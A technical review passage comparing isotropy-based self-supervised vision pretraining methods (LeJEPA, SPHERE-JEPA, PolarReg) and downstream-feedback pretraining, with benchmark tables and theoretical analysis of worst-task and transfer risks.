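A linear probe on a large LeJEPA vision transformer (ViT-H/14) pretrained on ImageNet reached 79% accuracy. Balestriero and LeCun also pretrained small networks on Galaxy10, which has 11,000 training images of galaxies in ten classes, and compared them with small DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs. With the encoders frozen and all the labels available, the best LeJEPA network classified 78.2% of the galaxies correctly, compared with 71.4% for DINOv3 and 67.6% for DINOv2. After full fine-tuning, its lead over DINOv3 shrank to 1.7 percentage points. These results are good evidence for pretraining on one's own data when it looks unlike ordinary photographs. They provide little evidence about isotropy, because only the LeJEPA networks were pretrained on galaxies.

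They don't report worst-group accuracy or a worst-task figure, but a worst-task figure can be calculated from their transfer results. The table covers eight datasets, including textures, aircraft, flowers and pets. For each encoder, it shows the largest gap, in percentage points, between that encoder and the best of the four on the same dataset. All four were trained on ImageNet, and STOP is a modification of I-JEPA.

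| Encoder | Parameters | Passes through ImageNet | 1 label per class | 10 labels per class | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA, ViT-L | 304 million | 100 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| LeJEPA, ConvNeXt | 660 million | 100 | 5.6 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| I-JEPA, ViT-H | 632 million | 300 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| I-JEPA with STOP, ViT-H | 632 million | 300 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 4.4 |

If isotropy mainly helps the worst task when labels are scarce, LeJEPA should do best on the left of the table. Instead, its vision transformer has the largest shortfalls there, on pets with one label per class and on CIFAR-100 with ten. But that model is half the size of the I-JEPA encoders and was trained for a third as many passes. The table therefore doesn't refute the theory, though it also doesn't show isotropy helping the worst task.

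LeJEPA's training loss may be more useful as a guide to average performance. Across many training settings, its rank correlation with probe accuracy was about 0.85, and dividing the loss by $\lambda^{0.4}$ raised the correlation to about 0.99. Accuracy was measured on the pretraining dataset's own labels, so a low loss doesn't show that the encoder will do well on other tasks.

### Why SPHERE-JEPA prefers a sphere

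Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026), in *SPHERE-JEPA*, reach a different answer to the same question. They find that the best embedding spreads its vectors uniformly over the surface of a sphere. Three changes in the assumptions explain the disagreement:

| | LeJEPA | SPHERE-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings considered | Densities that fill the whole space | Also distributions on closed surfaces |
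| Neighbours used | All within a fixed distance | A fixed number, however far away |
| Tasks | Labels with a fixed average slope, equal in all directions | Labels with limited curvature and almost unlimited slope |

A density that fills the whole space has to fall off somewhere, so some queries have more neighbours on one side than the other. A uniform distribution on a sphere has constant density and no edge, which removes this source of bias. LeJEPA's theorem could not yield this solution because it doesn't cover distributions confined to a surface.

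The choice of tasks matters as much. In Euclidean space, a label can be linear, with no curvature and a slope of any size. As the permitted slope grows, the worst-case bias grows without limit for every density, including the Gaussian. On a sphere, a label that isn't constant has to curve, so limiting its curvature also limits its slope. The Gaussian therefore does worse than the sphere partly because of which labels Nicollier and colleagues allow. Their analysis of linear probes requires only equal variance in every direction, which both distributions have, so the other argument for the sphere comes from kernel probes.

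The two targets are close in practice. In 256 dimensions, vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian have an average length of 16 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so they lie near a sphere. Consistent with this, the results are mixed. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models trained without a teacher network.

| Test | Encoder | Pretraining runs | LeJEPA | SPHERE-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe | ViT-B | 1 | 59.2 | 61.0 |
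| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | ViT-B | 1 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| ImageNet-100, linear probe | ViT-Tiny | 4 | 70.7 | 71.9 |
| ImageNet-100, linear probe | ResNet-18 | 4 | 72.5 | 71.2 |
| Galaxy10, linear probe | ResNet-50 | 4 | 75.0 | 72.1 |

The theory predicts the clearest gain for nearest neighbours, but there was none on ImageNet. The sphere performed clearly better on a retrieval test with computer-generated textures, which was designed to depend on nearest neighbours (a mean average precision of 91.8 against 85.5). Adding a slowly updated teacher network raised LeJEPA's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 59.2% to 68.2%, a much larger gain than from changing the shape of the embedding. The teacher had been left out of LeJEPA because it isn't needed to prevent collapse.

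The worst-task results don't show which method is better either. On seven transfer datasets, SPHERE-JEPA without a teacher was never more than 0.5 points behind LeJEPA, while LeJEPA was 5.8 points behind on flowers. With a teacher, SPHERE-JEPA was 6.2 points behind on flowers, and LeJEPA was never more than 2.6 points behind. These are single training runs, so either result could be partly due to chance.

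### Other tests of isotropy

Das and Chaudhari (2026) show in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that SIGReg often fails to enforce its target. They constructed batches of 256 vectors in 64 dimensions that used only some of those dimensions, and optimised them to score well. SIGReg's test accepted every batch that used 48 dimensions and 90% of those that used only 32.

The reason is that a random projection mixes all the dimensions, so a missing one barely changes the result. If vectors use $r$ of $d$ dimensions, the variance of their projections differs between directions, and the variance of those differences is

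$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}.$$

For $r = 48$ and $d = 64$, this is 0.010. Sampling noise is about 2 divided by the batch size, or 0.008 for a batch of 256, which is enough to hide the difference. Checking more directions doesn't help, but a batch of 1,024 reduces the noise to 0.002, and the test then rejects the collapsed batches. In actual LeJEPA training, the effective number of dimensions also stayed well below the full number. Anyone who uses SIGReg with small batches should measure the effective number of dimensions rather than infer it from a low loss.

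Das and Chaudhari also argue that exact isotropy is the wrong goal. When an image's views disagree, as they often do for ambiguous images, shortening their vectors reduces the distance between them. LeJEPA's view-matching term therefore gives ambiguous images shorter vectors. In an isotropic Gaussian, however, length is independent of direction. Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with one penalty on the distribution of lengths and another on the angles between images, which raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 78.9% to 81.0%. When they also forced length and direction to be independent, accuracy fell to 80.0%.

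On the full ImageNet, a refined version called PolarReg improved on the best LeJEPA variant by 1.8 points and matched it with 4.7 times fewer passes. PolarReg still spreads the directions evenly, so these results count against the exact Gaussian but not against spreading vectors out. They also measure accuracy on one task at a time. Das and Chaudhari object, plausibly, that natural tasks have structure and can benefit from unequal variances. But an average gain on ImageNet doesn't show how well the features work on an unusual task.

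Some evidence favours the Gaussian. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) compared regularisers for game-playing agents, and the full SIGReg loss gave the best overall performance. VICReg, which equalises variances without requiring a Gaussian, improved a similar share of the games but had a smaller average gain. The agents trained on the task itself, so these experiments don't test transfer to an unknown task. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) lists other proposed targets, including Gaussians confined to a subspace and Gaussians with their negative values cut off. Because there are many candidates and the differences are small, the shape of the embedding is reasonable to tune but a poor basis for a safety guarantee.

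### Learning from a few downstream examples

People who say that they don't know the downstream tasks often know something about them. Ke and Fanti (2026), in *Value-Based Pre-Training With Downstream Feedback*, use a small labelled sample to steer the continued pretraining of an existing model. The labels never enter the model's own loss. They train a second, small network, the task designer, which decides how to turn unlabelled data into a pretext task:

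1. The designer proposes a task for a batch of unlabelled data. For text, it can move some of the target probability from the true next word to other likely words. For images, it chooses masks or views.
2. Calculate the gradient $g_{\text{pre}}$ of the pretext loss on this task, and the gradient $g_{\text{down}}$ of the loss on the labelled feedback examples.
3. Train the designer to increase the product $g_{\text{down}}^\top g_{\text{pre}}$.
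4. Update the model on the pretext loss alone, treating the designer's task as fixed.

For a small step of size $\eta$, the update lowers the feedback loss by about $\eta\, g_{\text{down}}^\top g_{\text{pre}}$, so the product estimates how useful the pretext task is at that step. The guarantee covers only one step, and Ke and Fanti don't claim it extends to a whole training run.

The designer received 1,024 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, while language models continued pretraining on mathematical text. Both methods had the same training time. The feedback did not include MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

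| Parameters | GSM8K, standard | GSM8K, with feedback | MMLU, standard | MMLU, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.2 | 22.7 | 38.1 | 35.0 |
| 4 billion | 56.5 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 53.5 |
| 7 billion | 65.3 | 66.2 | 58.8 | 58.7 |

(A single run with a newer model of 0.5 billion parameters gained 7.4 points. The results table labels that row MATH, a harder benchmark, but the text calls it GSM8K.)

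With the 4-billion model, random feedback scored 54.3%, below standard pretraining, so the content of the feedback matters. Soft targets taken from the model's own predictions, with no feedback, scored 57.6%, achieving almost half of the gain. After Ke and Fanti removed text resembling the test problems from the training data, the advantage fell from 2.5 points to 0.8. That is smaller than the variation between runs in the original comparison, so the experiment needs repeating to confirm the remaining gain.

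For images, they used feedback from segmentation and depth estimation with a large DINOv3 encoder. Segmentation overlap rose from 51.3% to 52.5%, and depth error fell from 0.575 to 0.552. ImageNet accuracy, which wasn't part of the feedback, rose by half a point.

### The risk for tasks outside the feedback

The smallest language model lost 3.1 points on MMLU, about as much as it gained on GSM8K. That loss was nearly a quarter of its margin over random guessing, which scores 25% on MMLU. On image retrieval, scores improved on five of six tests and fell slightly on the hardest one.

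The product of gradients explains how this can happen. Suppose the feedback gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the designer finds a pretext task with gradient $(1, -2)$. The product is 1, so the designer counts the pretext task as useful. But if another downstream task has gradient $(0, 1)$, its product with the pretext gradient is −2, and the loss on that downstream task rises twice as fast as the feedback loss falls. The designer has no information about that task, so they have no reason to avoid the harm.

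Feedback from several tasks reduces the risk for those tasks. Ke and Fanti used a weighted sum of the gradients for mathematics, general knowledge and programming. In single runs, scores rose by 1.0 point on mathematics and 0.3 points on general knowledge, and didn't change on programming. A weighted sum can still favor some tasks at the expense of another. The minimax version would give more weight to whichever task lags.

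The feedback can also pass on biases from the labelled sample. If nearly all the waterbirds in the sample appear on water, a pretext task that teaches the model about water will lower the feedback loss. Keeping labels out of the model's loss doesn't prevent this, so a small balanced sample is probably safer here too than a larger biased one.

### When the labelled sample is too small

Teng, Huang and He (2021) show theoretically, in *Can Pretext-Based Self-Supervised Learning Be Boosted by Downstream Data?*, that using downstream data during pretraining can hurt downstream performance. They start from a known result about an input $x$, a pretext label $z$ and a downstream label $y$. If $x$ and $z$ are independent given $y$, every feature that helps predict $z$ is also informative about $y$. In a Gaussian setting, the number of labelled examples needed then grows with the dimension of $y$.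 Without this independence, the encoder also learns features unrelated to $y$, so the number grows with the dimension of $z$, which is usually larger.

Real data rarely meet this condition. One could try to enforce it by training a processor $f$ that filters the input before pretraining. The filtered input $f(x)$ should satisfy two criteria:

- It predicts $y$ as well as possible.
- It has no remaining correlation with $z$ once $y$ is accounted for.

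Teng and colleagues train the processor to predict $y$ well and $z$ badly, and prove that for some data distributions this would work with unlimited data. But if the number of downstream examples is small compared with the dimension of $f(x)$, then for some distributions the trained processor can't meet both criteria, even with unlimited pretext data. Unlimited labels later on can't fix this, because the processor has already removed information.

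Overfitting explains the result. With 100 labelled images and 512 features, a linear layer can usually fit any labels perfectly, even if the features are noise. The part of the loss that concerns $y$ is then equally low for a core feature and a useless one. The other part is lower when the processor removes whatever predicts the pretext label, which may include the core feature. Teng and colleagues also prove that more flexible processors need more downstream examples, and in their experiments a processor trained on too few examples significantly reduced downstream performance.

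The theorem doesn't apply directly to Ke and Fanti's method, whose designer adjusts the pretext task but doesn't filter the inputs that the finished model will receive. Their model also starts with features from earlier pretraining. But the method has the same underlying problem, that a small sample may not identify which features matter. Before using feedback in a full run, one can train the designer on half of the labelled examples and check whether the loss on the other half falls too. If it doesn't, ordinary pretraining followed by a probe on all the labels is safer.
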